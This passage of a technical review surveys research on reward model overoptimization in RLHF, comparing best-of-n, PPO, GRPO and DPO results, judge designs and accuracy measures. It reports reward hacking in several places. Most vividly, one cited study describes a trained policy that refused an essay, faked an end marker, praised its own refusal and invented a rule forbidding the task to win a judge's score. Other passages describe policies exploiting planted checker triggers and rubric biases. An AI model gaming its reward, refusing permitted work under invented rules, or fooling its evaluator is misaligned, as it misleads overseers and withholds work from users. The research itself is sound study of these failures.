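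They also calculate the effect of training a fresh reward model at regular intervals. If each of $k$ reward models covers an equal share of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. Going from one reward model to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains. The survey also finds the basic pattern highly consistent across later training methods and model sizes.

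One prompt in the appendix follows the averages less neatly. It asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples from the policy, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 30, the top answer was a meaningless sentence about stirring liquid, and among 100 it was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose each time and the gold reward fell. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and its gold reward was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and the results don't show any that the proxy shares.

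### Ensembles in best-of-n and PPO

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models: a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. Coste, Anwar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five copies of each reward model with different random seeds. During optimization, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five.

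With best-of-n, both methods prevented overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With PPO, they reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Most PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, which is not directly comparable with the best-of-n figure because it is calculated differently.

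The difference between random and systematic error may explain these results. The five reward models share their data and base model, so changing the seed should mostly change their random errors. If one model overrates a response by chance, another will probably give it a lower score. An error that all five learned from the data would remain, and PPO can make the affected responses more common than best-of-n can. Coste and colleagues didn't check which errors the models shared, so this explanation is untested.

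Best-of-n can also overoptimize reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, plots true performance as the number of samples grows to 32. On MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems, best-of-n overoptimized many reward models within that range, which reaches a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats.

### Reward models that differ only in PPO

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods more directly in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained several kinds of reward model on MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses. A standard Bradley-Terry model learned from the share of people who preferred each response, and another learned only from the majority vote. A Gaussian model produced an average score and a variance to represent disagreement. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct,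 and a reward model with 13 billion parameters supplied the gold reward.

In best-of-n with up to 64 samples, the three models did about equally well. In PPO, the gold reward soon fell with the majority-vote and Gaussian models but did not fall rapidly with the standard model. A developer who compared them by best-of-n on the starting policy's samples would have had little reason to prefer one. RewardBench scores would have favored the models that did worse in PPO, with 71.7% for the standard model, 73.2% for the Gaussian one and 75.9% for the majority-vote one. The standard model was the most accurate on PPE's human votes, at 59.3% against 57.7% and 57.1%, but these gaps are small.

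Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. The scale of the scores may also have contributed. Fang and colleagues found that training on vote shares produces smaller differences between scores than training on majority votes. For the Gaussian model, they prove that multiplying all its averages and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so preference data alone can't determine its scale. Scale doesn't affect best-of-n or pairwise accuracy, which depend only on the order of the scores, but in PPO larger scores have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. All the runs used the same KL coefficient of 0.02. If the training code didn't rescale the scores, some reward models may have changed the policy more simply because their scores were larger. Repeating the runs with scores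 adjusted to the same spread on the starting policy's outputs would show how much of the decline remains.

Fang and colleagues propose adding two rough labels to each response, one for whether it passes a low threshold of quality and one for whether it passes a high threshold. These labels fix the scale, and the resulting reward models did better than the other three in best-of-n and stayed stable in PPO. But the labels come from another strong reward model or from large language models acting as judges, so the improvement may come as much from better information as from the fixed scale.

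### Test sets that track overoptimization

The degree of overoptimization that Kim and colleagues tried to predict with fixed test sets, γ, compares two best-of-n curves, to which they fitted Gao and colleagues' formula:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{k} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $k$ is the end of the measured range, $f$ is the curve for selection by the true reward, and $g$ is the curve for selection by the reward model. A reward model that selects perfectly has a γ of 0, and one whose selections bring no improvement has a γ of 1. Measuring γ took over 500,000 scores from each reward model.

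Despite its name, γ can be well above zero even when the gold reward never falls. In the noise model with equal spreads, the reward model achieves about 71% of the possible gain at every n, which gives a γ of 0.29. Of the 28 values that Kim and colleagues report for true accuracy, from 14 reward models and two policies, only one exceeds 1. The measure therefore mostly reflects how much of the possible gain a reward model misses, and a slow rise in gold reward can give the same γ as a rise followed by a fall.

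They compared 16 test-set designs. The following table adds more designs to those in the previous section and again gives r² between test scores and γ. Under strict scoring, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores every right solution above every wrong one. Average scoring gives the share of right-wrong pairs that the model ranks correctly.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
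|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One from the mixture of models | Single pair | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4o in three styles | Strict | 0.214 | 0.068 |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles | One by GPT-4o in three styles | Average | 0.408 | 0.318 |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles | Three from the mixture | Average | 0.678 | 0.687 |
| Three from the mixture | Three from the mixture | Average | 0.892 | 0.711 |
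| Three from the mixture | Three from the mixture | Strict | 0.943 | 0.841 |

The best designs used several solutions from different models and kept right and wrong solutions similar in everything but correctness. Rewriting one solution in three styles, as RM-Bench does, was a poor substitute for three separate solutions. Style variations test whether style affects a reward model's scores, but every version of a wrong solution contains the same mathematical mistake.

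Kim and colleagues also tried three right and three wrong responses per prompt for code and safety, with nine reward models. For code, this design predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, the r² was not significant, though the Spearman correlation was above 0.6.

They recommend using γ to check a benchmark, but warn developers not to choose a design just because it tracks γ closely. A test set whose r² with γ was close to 0.9 had an r² of 0.74 with PPO results, while another design reached more than 0.83 with PPO. They suggest that strict scoring suits best-of-n, where only the top response counts, and that PPO depends more on a stable signal across many responses. PPO results also depend on the algorithm's settings, which γ does not capture. They had PPO results for only ten reward models on one policy and nine on the other, so the difference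 between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. The advice is still sensible, because they measured γ only up to n = 1,024, or 5.93 nats, and a PPO run can go much further.

In their own PPO runs, best-of-n nevertheless predicted the ranking of reward models well. For the ten reward models that they used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, the rankings by best-of-64 and PPO have a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. Scores ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% with best-of-64 but only from 26.0% to 30.2% with PPO. The narrow PPO range suggests that training changed the policy little, which would have helped a test on samples from the starting policy remain valid. The learning rate was a tenth of that in Fang and colleagues' runs, and the KL coefficient was 0.05 instead of 0.02.

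## Reward quality measured while the policy trains

Kim and colleagues measured reward models on the starting policy's samples and evaluated the policies after PPO. Neither measurement shows how the reward models' accuracy changed during training. Two experiments from 2026 follow training step by step, and their results seem to disagree. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, a gold judge's scores for some policies fell late in training while the reward model's scores kept rising. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found that their reward stayed about as close to the truth at the end of training as at the beginning.

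### Logging errors at every step

Every training step produces scored responses. A developer who adds a trustworthy label to each response and keeps that label out of the training signal can track how the reward model's errors change during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which studies the effect of deliberate errors in an answer checker, does this with the 256 responses from each training step, so it needs no extra samples.

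The log tracks two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the reward model accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. It's best to track them separately because overall accuracy also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a reward model accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. If the share of the policy's answers that are right rises from 50% to 80%, overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 88%, even though the reward model is no better.

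Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, combine the two rates in a single number:

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

For a reward of 0 or 1, $J$ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, counting a tie as half a success. If the errors are random, the policy learns at a speed proportional to $J$. The policy learns nothing when $J$ is zero, and it learns to give wrong answers when $J$ is negative.

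One training step gives only a rough estimate of the FPR. If 70% of a step's 256 answers are right, the FPR is measured on the 77 wrong ones, and an FPR of 10% has a standard error of at least 3.4 points. Averaging over ten steps reduces that to about 1.1 points. The true uncertainty is larger because answers to the same prompt often share an error.

This method works when a program can check the answers. For open-ended writing, researchers need a gold judge.

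### Direct and reasoning judges in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trains policies to write short stories. Its gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories to prefer the story with more votes. It agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, and smaller Qwen3 models were trained on those labels to act as reward models.

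These smaller judges come in two kinds. A direct judge, trained by supervised fine-tuning on the gold judge's verdicts, reads two stories and immediately names the better one. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The two kinds of judge therefore differ in training method as well as format.

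Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges at every size on held-out pairs of human stories with gold labels, though the margin varied. Training raised the accuracy of the reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. It also improved the direct judges substantially.

The policies trained with online direct preference optimization (online DPO). At each step the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the trainer dropped the pair. Otherwise it raised the probability of the preferred story relative to the other. A typical run lasted about 460 steps, or 88,000 prompts.

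Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold judge compared them with stories from other runs and other steps. The results produced Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. Only differences between ratings matter. A policy that leads by $d$ points has an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a policy 100 points ahead should win about 64% of comparisons.

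Eight combinations of policy size and judge size had a run with each kind of judge. The table shows how far the best policy from the direct judge was ahead of the best policy from the reasoning judge:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead at the peak, Elo | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
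| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The direct judge produced the higher peak in seven of eight cases, although it was less accurate on human stories. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals account only for the choice of comparisons. They don't account for variation between training runs, and each combination ran once.

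A separate test that kept the format the same gave a similar result. It used reasoning judges saved at different stages of their own training. The judge with 79.2% accuracy on held-out pairs trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

Policies trained with direct judges also lost fewer Elo points between their peak and the end of training, 60 on average compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. The clearest decline came with a policy and reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each. This policy overoptimized between steps 320 and 460, when its rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

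The average of 60 is weaker evidence because the ratings are noisy. Between steps 450 and 460, that policy's rating fell by 76 points, and the rating of another policy, whose reasoning judge was untrained, rose by 128. The highest of 47 noisy ratings will usually be well above the last one, even if quality has stopped changing. This effect alone could explain much of the loss with direct judges.

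*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* hypothesizes that reasoning judges became less accurate as the stories changed, but it did not test this. The ratings follow the policy, and the saved data can't reliably match the two judges' verdicts on individual stories. The ranking could have reversed without any change in accuracy, because in DPO a wrong verdict does more damage on some pairs than on others. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions.

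### Can a gold judge be trusted late in training?

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* includes a small check with another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The Qwen3 model compared the best policies from the two kinds of judge on 80 prompts. Half the comparisons used 4B policies trained with 4B judges, and half used 4B policies trained with 14B judges. Policies from direct judges won 42 of the 80. The paper calls this inconclusive, which is fair on the question of which kind of judge is better. But the gold ratings imply about 60 wins, so most of the advantage in those ratings may be specific to the gold judge.

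Another reason for doubt is that, with a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A reader might like one such story, but the gold judge had no information about how many were alike.

A related experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a gold judge can fail. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and followed policies for up to 1,200 steps. All the policies trained with direct judges of any size overoptimized, though larger judges delayed it. The gold score of policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

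Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to cheat. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, and praised the refusal as correct. It then invented a rule that forbade the essay. They inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. The trick still worked on the gold judge after they rewrote its instructions to warn of it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

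Reasoning judges did better than direct judges here but worse in the story experiment. The judges' training explains part of the difference. The successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage and trained the judges with GRPO alone, as the story experiment did, the policies overoptimized much as they had with direct judges. Agreement with the gold judge on fixed data did little to predict this. For judges with 4 billion parameters, it was 85.9 with the imitation stage and 85.1 without it, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

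In both experiments, the judges most like the gold judge did best. These were direct judges in the story experiment, where the gold judge gave direct verdicts, and judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning in the other experiment, where it reasoned first. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward model that misses the same flaws as the gold judge will look better than it is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises this possibility for its own result and suggests partly checking for it by comparing the gold judge with the untrained model it came from, on both early and late stories.

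### A reward checked against known answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor avoided the problem by using mathematics. Their reward model is a language model of about 26 billion parameters with an added output layer for choosing between named options. It reads a problem and a response, but not the reference answer, and returns the probability that the response's final answer is correct. They average over both orders of the options and adjust the probabilities with two parameters. They fitted these two parameters on four other models' answers to mathematics problems in PPE, 1,024 answers in total, and then froze them.

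The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO for 100 steps, generating eight answers to each of 32 problems per step. A program compared all 25,600 answers with the reference answers, but training did not use the results. A second run used an ordinary judge with the same base model. This judge's probability comes from the letters of the two options, and it had the same two-parameter adjustment.

The table compares reward quality on fixed data with reward quality on the policy's own answers. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, which may be to a different problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

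| Reward model and measure | PPE, five subjects | PPE, mathematics | Policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model, AUROC | 0.809 | 0.877 | 0.956 |
| Decision model, calibration error | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Decision model, Brier score | 0.184 | – | 0.077 |
| Ordinary judge, AUROC | 0.709 | – | 0.943 |
| Ordinary judge, calibration error | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.141 |
| Ordinary judge, Brier score | 0.222 | – | 0.106 |

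Both reward models separated right from wrong answers better on the policy's outputs than on fixed data. The decision model's calibration became somewhat worse, though its starting error of 0.048 is biased low because it was measured on the same answers used for the adjustment. The ordinary judge's calibration error more than doubled.

The AUROC values are high partly because a reward model can get many comparisons between answers to different problems right by recognizing which problems are too hard for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. GRPO depends on telling apart answers to the same problem, which was harder. When only one of the eight answers was right, the decision model ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the ordinary judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

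Agnihotri and Kapoor report the gap between average reward and true accuracy at each step. It stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps, so the reward slightly underestimated accuracy. The ordinary judge's gap was between −0.09 and −0.13. The on-policy values in the table are pooled over the whole run, so they could hide a trend.

Reward quality can change even if the gap stays the same. In an invented example, 70% of answers are right, and right answers get an average reward of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.10. The overall average reward is 0.66, which is 0.04 below the 0.70 share of right answers, so the gap is −0.04. If the two averages moved to 0.81 and 0.31, the gap would be the same, but the reward would separate right answers from wrong ones much less clearly.

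The policy's results make a large undetected decline in reward quality unlikely. Training with the reward model raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy reached 76.9% when reference answers provided the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random. Responses grew longer, but by about as much as with reference answers, so the policy was probably not exploiting the reward model by writing longer responses.

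A third run used only the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy solved at most three times in eight. The decision model became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when 17% were right. Its AUROC was 0.89 and its calibration error was 0.11. The share of wrong answers that it accepted stayed at 9–10% over all 50 steps. Changing the problems moved the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers from about −0.05 to +0.11, far more than 100 steps of training had moved it.

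These results count against the view that a reward model must get worse as the policy trains. But they come from single runs on mathematics, by employees of FuturixAI, which built the decision model. More runs might have given different results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of another judge in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

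### Other rewards tracked during training

Few other researchers have published reward accuracy by training step. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all known error rates come from fixed outputs. The exceptions mostly use other kinds of reward than a trained reward model:

| Reward | Quantity tracked | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own majority answer | Share of rewards that were correct | From 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps |
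| Weak judge with medical criteria | Errors among newly credited criteria | From 39% to 65% |
| Strong judge with medical criteria | The same | No such trend |
| Incomplete tests for programs | Wrong programs accepted | No growth over 800 steps |
| Rule-based checker for mathematics | Right answers rejected | High throughout, about 20% of responses on average |

The medical figures come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses three leading language models from different developers to check the judge that supplies the reward. With weak judges, the policy learned to satisfy only part of a compound criterion or to mention a topic without addressing it. The last row comes from *TinyV* (2025), in which a language model identified correct answers that the rules had rejected, often because of their format.

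In these runs, rewards from strong judges and fixed tests did not get worse, but rewards that depend on the policy's own answers or on a weak judge did. Two other results are consistent with that decline. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) reports that, in a synthetic task, a trained verifier had poor accuracy on the outputs of a policy that had trained against it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a reward model that scores individual steps in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) lost accuracy as the policy trained when the reward model was not updated. The paper's remedy is to keep training the reward model on the policy's latest outputs.

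An error becomes more common only if the policy can find it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* adds known errors to a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted answers containing a trigger only half the time, the policy did not exploit the trigger. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds eight biases to a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

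### Why the two experiments may differ

The story experiment tracks ratings of the policy and the mathematics experiment tracks errors of the reward model, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But only one shows overoptimization, and several differences between the experiments could explain that.

The task is probably the most important difference. A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong regardless of how the policy words it, and a judge much stronger than the policy can often work out the solution. In a story, wording is a large part of what the judge has to evaluate, so a policy can change its style to raise the judge's score, and the judge has no separate fact to check the story against. The mathematics experiment also has a better measure of truth, because reference answers stay correct however much the policy changes.

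The length of training also matters. The mathematics run used 3,200 problems, while the story runs used about 88,000 prompts. Training steps in different experiments are not equivalent, but a story run stopped at 100 steps would have ended before the decline. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that policies start exploiting their reward late in training.

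Those peaks also suggest that the policy's size matters, because the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best at the end. A larger policy may find the judge's weaknesses sooner. In the mathematics experiment, the policy had 1.7 billion parameters and the reward model about 26 billion, which is close to the most favourable case. Larger judges also helped in the story experiment. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, the peak gold rating was 1,488 for a direct judge of 4 billion parameters and 1,719 for one of 14 billion.

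Extending the mathematics run to several hundred steps with an 8-billion-parameter policy, and logging both error rates, would test the effects of run length and policy size while keeping the task fixed. If the false positive rate stayed flat, the task would be the more likely explanation. For stories, people would have to judge pairs of stories from early and late in the same run.

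## Why accuracy on the policy's outputs may still be insufficient

Even when measured perfectly, accuracy on the policy's own outputs depends only on which of two responses scores higher, while many reinforcement learning algorithms also use the size of the difference. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still improve the policy extremely slowly. Shang and colleagues, a Princeton group that overlaps with the first, add that some wrong scores make training faster.

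### Reward variance

Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Like on-policy accuracy, it depends on both the reward model and the policy. Measuring it takes samples and scores but no labels.

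Like other policy gradient methods, PPO compares a response's score with the score expected for that prompt. The difference is called the response's advantage. In the simplest theoretical model, each response $y$ has its own parameter, which changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(x,y) - V(x))$, where $V(x)$ is the policy's average score for the prompt. If all the likely responses score about the same, these rates are close to zero. The objective is then nearly flat, meaning that small changes to the policy barely affect the average reward.

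In this invented example, a policy has three possible responses to a prompt. Reward models A and B both rank the responses correctly, and each model's rewards span the range from −1 to 1.

| Response | Starting probability | Score from A | Score from B | Rate of change with A | Rate of change with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Fair | 50% | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.365 | 0.015 |
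| Poor | 49% | −1 | −1 | −0.377 | −0.034 |

The reward variance is 0.57 with A but only 0.04 with B, because B gives nearly the same score to the two responses that make up 99% of the policy's output. If A's scores equal the true quality, quality initially rises about 15 times as fast with A as with B.

Real language models share parameters between responses. For these models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly once training begins, they also show that low variance prevents such rapid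 growth.

High variance in the training score helps the policy raise that score, which may differ from the true reward. *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement in the score has a lower bound proportional to the score's variance. The reward model's accuracy still determines whether true quality improves as the score rises.

Razin and colleagues then compare two reward models for the same starting policy. With the first, which is perfectly accurate, the policy can take arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in true reward. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly, but the policy achieves the gain quickly because one excellent response scores much higher than the rest. The proof shows only that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones are usually slow. A more detailed version of the theorem shows that both fast and slow reward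 models exist at almost every level of accuracy. This problem doesn't arise with best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

### Variance and accuracy in training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. The share of training prompts that came with pairs of the policy's own responses ranged from 0% to 100% across the five models, and the remaining prompts came with pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth, artificial reward model used the gold reward's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This preserves every ranking within a prompt, but the policy can learn almost nothing from that half.

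Each reward model's scores were rescaled to the same overall spread across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63% of the variation is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and gives the policy no information about which response to a prompt is better.

Training used RLOO, a simpler policy gradient method than PPO. The policy sampled two responses per prompt, so the size of each update depended directly on the difference between their scores. On-policy accuracy here means accuracy on the starting policy's outputs, and off-policy accuracy means accuracy on the UltraFeedback responses.

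| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by gold gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Artificial, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The last column follows from the published rank correlations, which are consistent with only one order. The artificial model did worse than four of the five imperfect ones, as the theory predicts. The gold reward has a variance of only 0.256, and for the first couple of epochs (each covering half the prompts), training on an imperfect reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and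 could fall in some cases.

The five trained models can't separate variance from on-policy accuracy, because both put them in exactly the same order. Only the artificial model sets the two apart. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with Pythia-1B, and the table gives Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch:

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
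|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.60 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0.71 |

On-policy accuracy predicted the gain better than variance did in three of the five rows, even though every row includes an artificial model designed to have high accuracy and low variance. With six reward models, a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. The combined measure, which averages variance with on-policy and off-policy accuracy, was the most consistent. The negative correlations for off-policy accuracy come partly from the design, because replacing UltraFeedback pairs with the policy's own pairs tends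 to lower off-policy accuracy while raising on-policy accuracy and variance.

### The best reward model for each policy

A reward model can separate one policy's likely responses well and another's poorly. Razin and colleagues prove that the better of two reward models can therefore change with the starting policy, even if the policies start with the same average true reward. They also trained six policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the first row:

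| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
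| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, although its lead on one of the four is within the variation between runs. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have lost most on the two 1B models without Meta's instruction tuning. Choosing by reward variance would have been worse. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it had the lowest on-policy accuracy and produced the smallest gold gain for four policies.

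The clearest reversal in the table disappeared when the algorithm changed from RLOO to GRPO. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B led by 0.04 with RLOO, but with GRPO the results for all four reward models were between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to rank. Low variance may also have contributed to the poor PPO results of the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' runs, but so could the other causes discussed earlier.

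### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Shang and colleagues count any difference between a reward model's score and the true reward as an error, even if the ranking is right. They ask how each error changes the speed at which the true reward rises:

| Response | Wrong score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Higher than the best response's score | Harmful: the policy may learn to produce it |
| Poor, but more likely than the best response | Above the policy's average, below the best response's score | Harmful: can delay learning |
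| Any except the best | Below the policy's average | Usually harmless |
| Very unlikely | Any | Harmless for a limited time |
| Fair, and more likely than the best response | Low | Can help |

A low score for a fair response can help training because the rate at which a response's probability changes is its advantage multiplied by its probability. Without the low score, a common, fair response can gain probability faster than a rare, excellent one and crowd it out. Once the policy produces the fair response almost every time, that response's advantage shrinks towards zero, and the excellent response is so rare that learning nearly stops.

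In the three-response example, B's low score for the fair response is an error of this kind. Training with A quickly moves the policy to the fair response. But with exact gradients and no KL penalty, the policy then takes more than 40 times as long as it does with B to reach a 50% probability of giving the excellent response. A is better for a short run and B for a longer one, although both have perfect accuracy.

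Shang and colleagues simulated a similar case with five possible responses. The true rewards were 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre response started at 50% and the best at 5%, 10% or 15%. Trained on the true reward, the policy first settled on the mediocre response and stalled. When the mediocre response scored −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. The difference between the two runs was greater when the best response was rarer at the start. If the two responses have enough in common, learning one can help the policy learn the other, but if learning them changes the parameters in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best response.

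The proof that errors on rare responses are harmless covers only responses below a certain starting probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The proof is therefore compatible with the example in the section on best-of-n and PPO, where a one-in-a-million phrase could end up in nearly every response. That calculation describes the end point of perfect optimization, which a short run may not approach.

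Shang and colleagues also found the trap in language models when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints let it learn both, but in about half the runs it learned neither, because such responses were so rare at the start. Partial rewards worked well with some other pairs of constraints.

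### Harm-aware accuracy

If training pushes a response down anyway, ranking it slightly too high may do no damage. Shang and colleagues build this into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Each test item has one better response $y^+$ and one or more worse responses $y^-$. Ordinary accuracy gives credit if $y^+$ scores above every $y^-$. Harm-aware accuracy gives credit if

$$\max_{y^-} r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar{V}(x)\big\}$$

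where $\bar{V}(x)$ is the average score of ten responses sampled from the policy. Suppose that average is 2, the better test response scores −1 and the worse one scores 0. Ordinary accuracy records a mistake, while harm-aware accuracy does not, because both scores are below the policy's average.

This adapts the measure to the policy without requiring labels for the policy's outputs, since the labelled responses can come from other models. But if the policy is much better than the models that wrote the test responses, nearly every worse response will score below the policy's average, so every reward model will get close to 100%. If the policy is much weaker than those models, the measure is almost the same as ordinary accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two never differed by more than 0.4 points.

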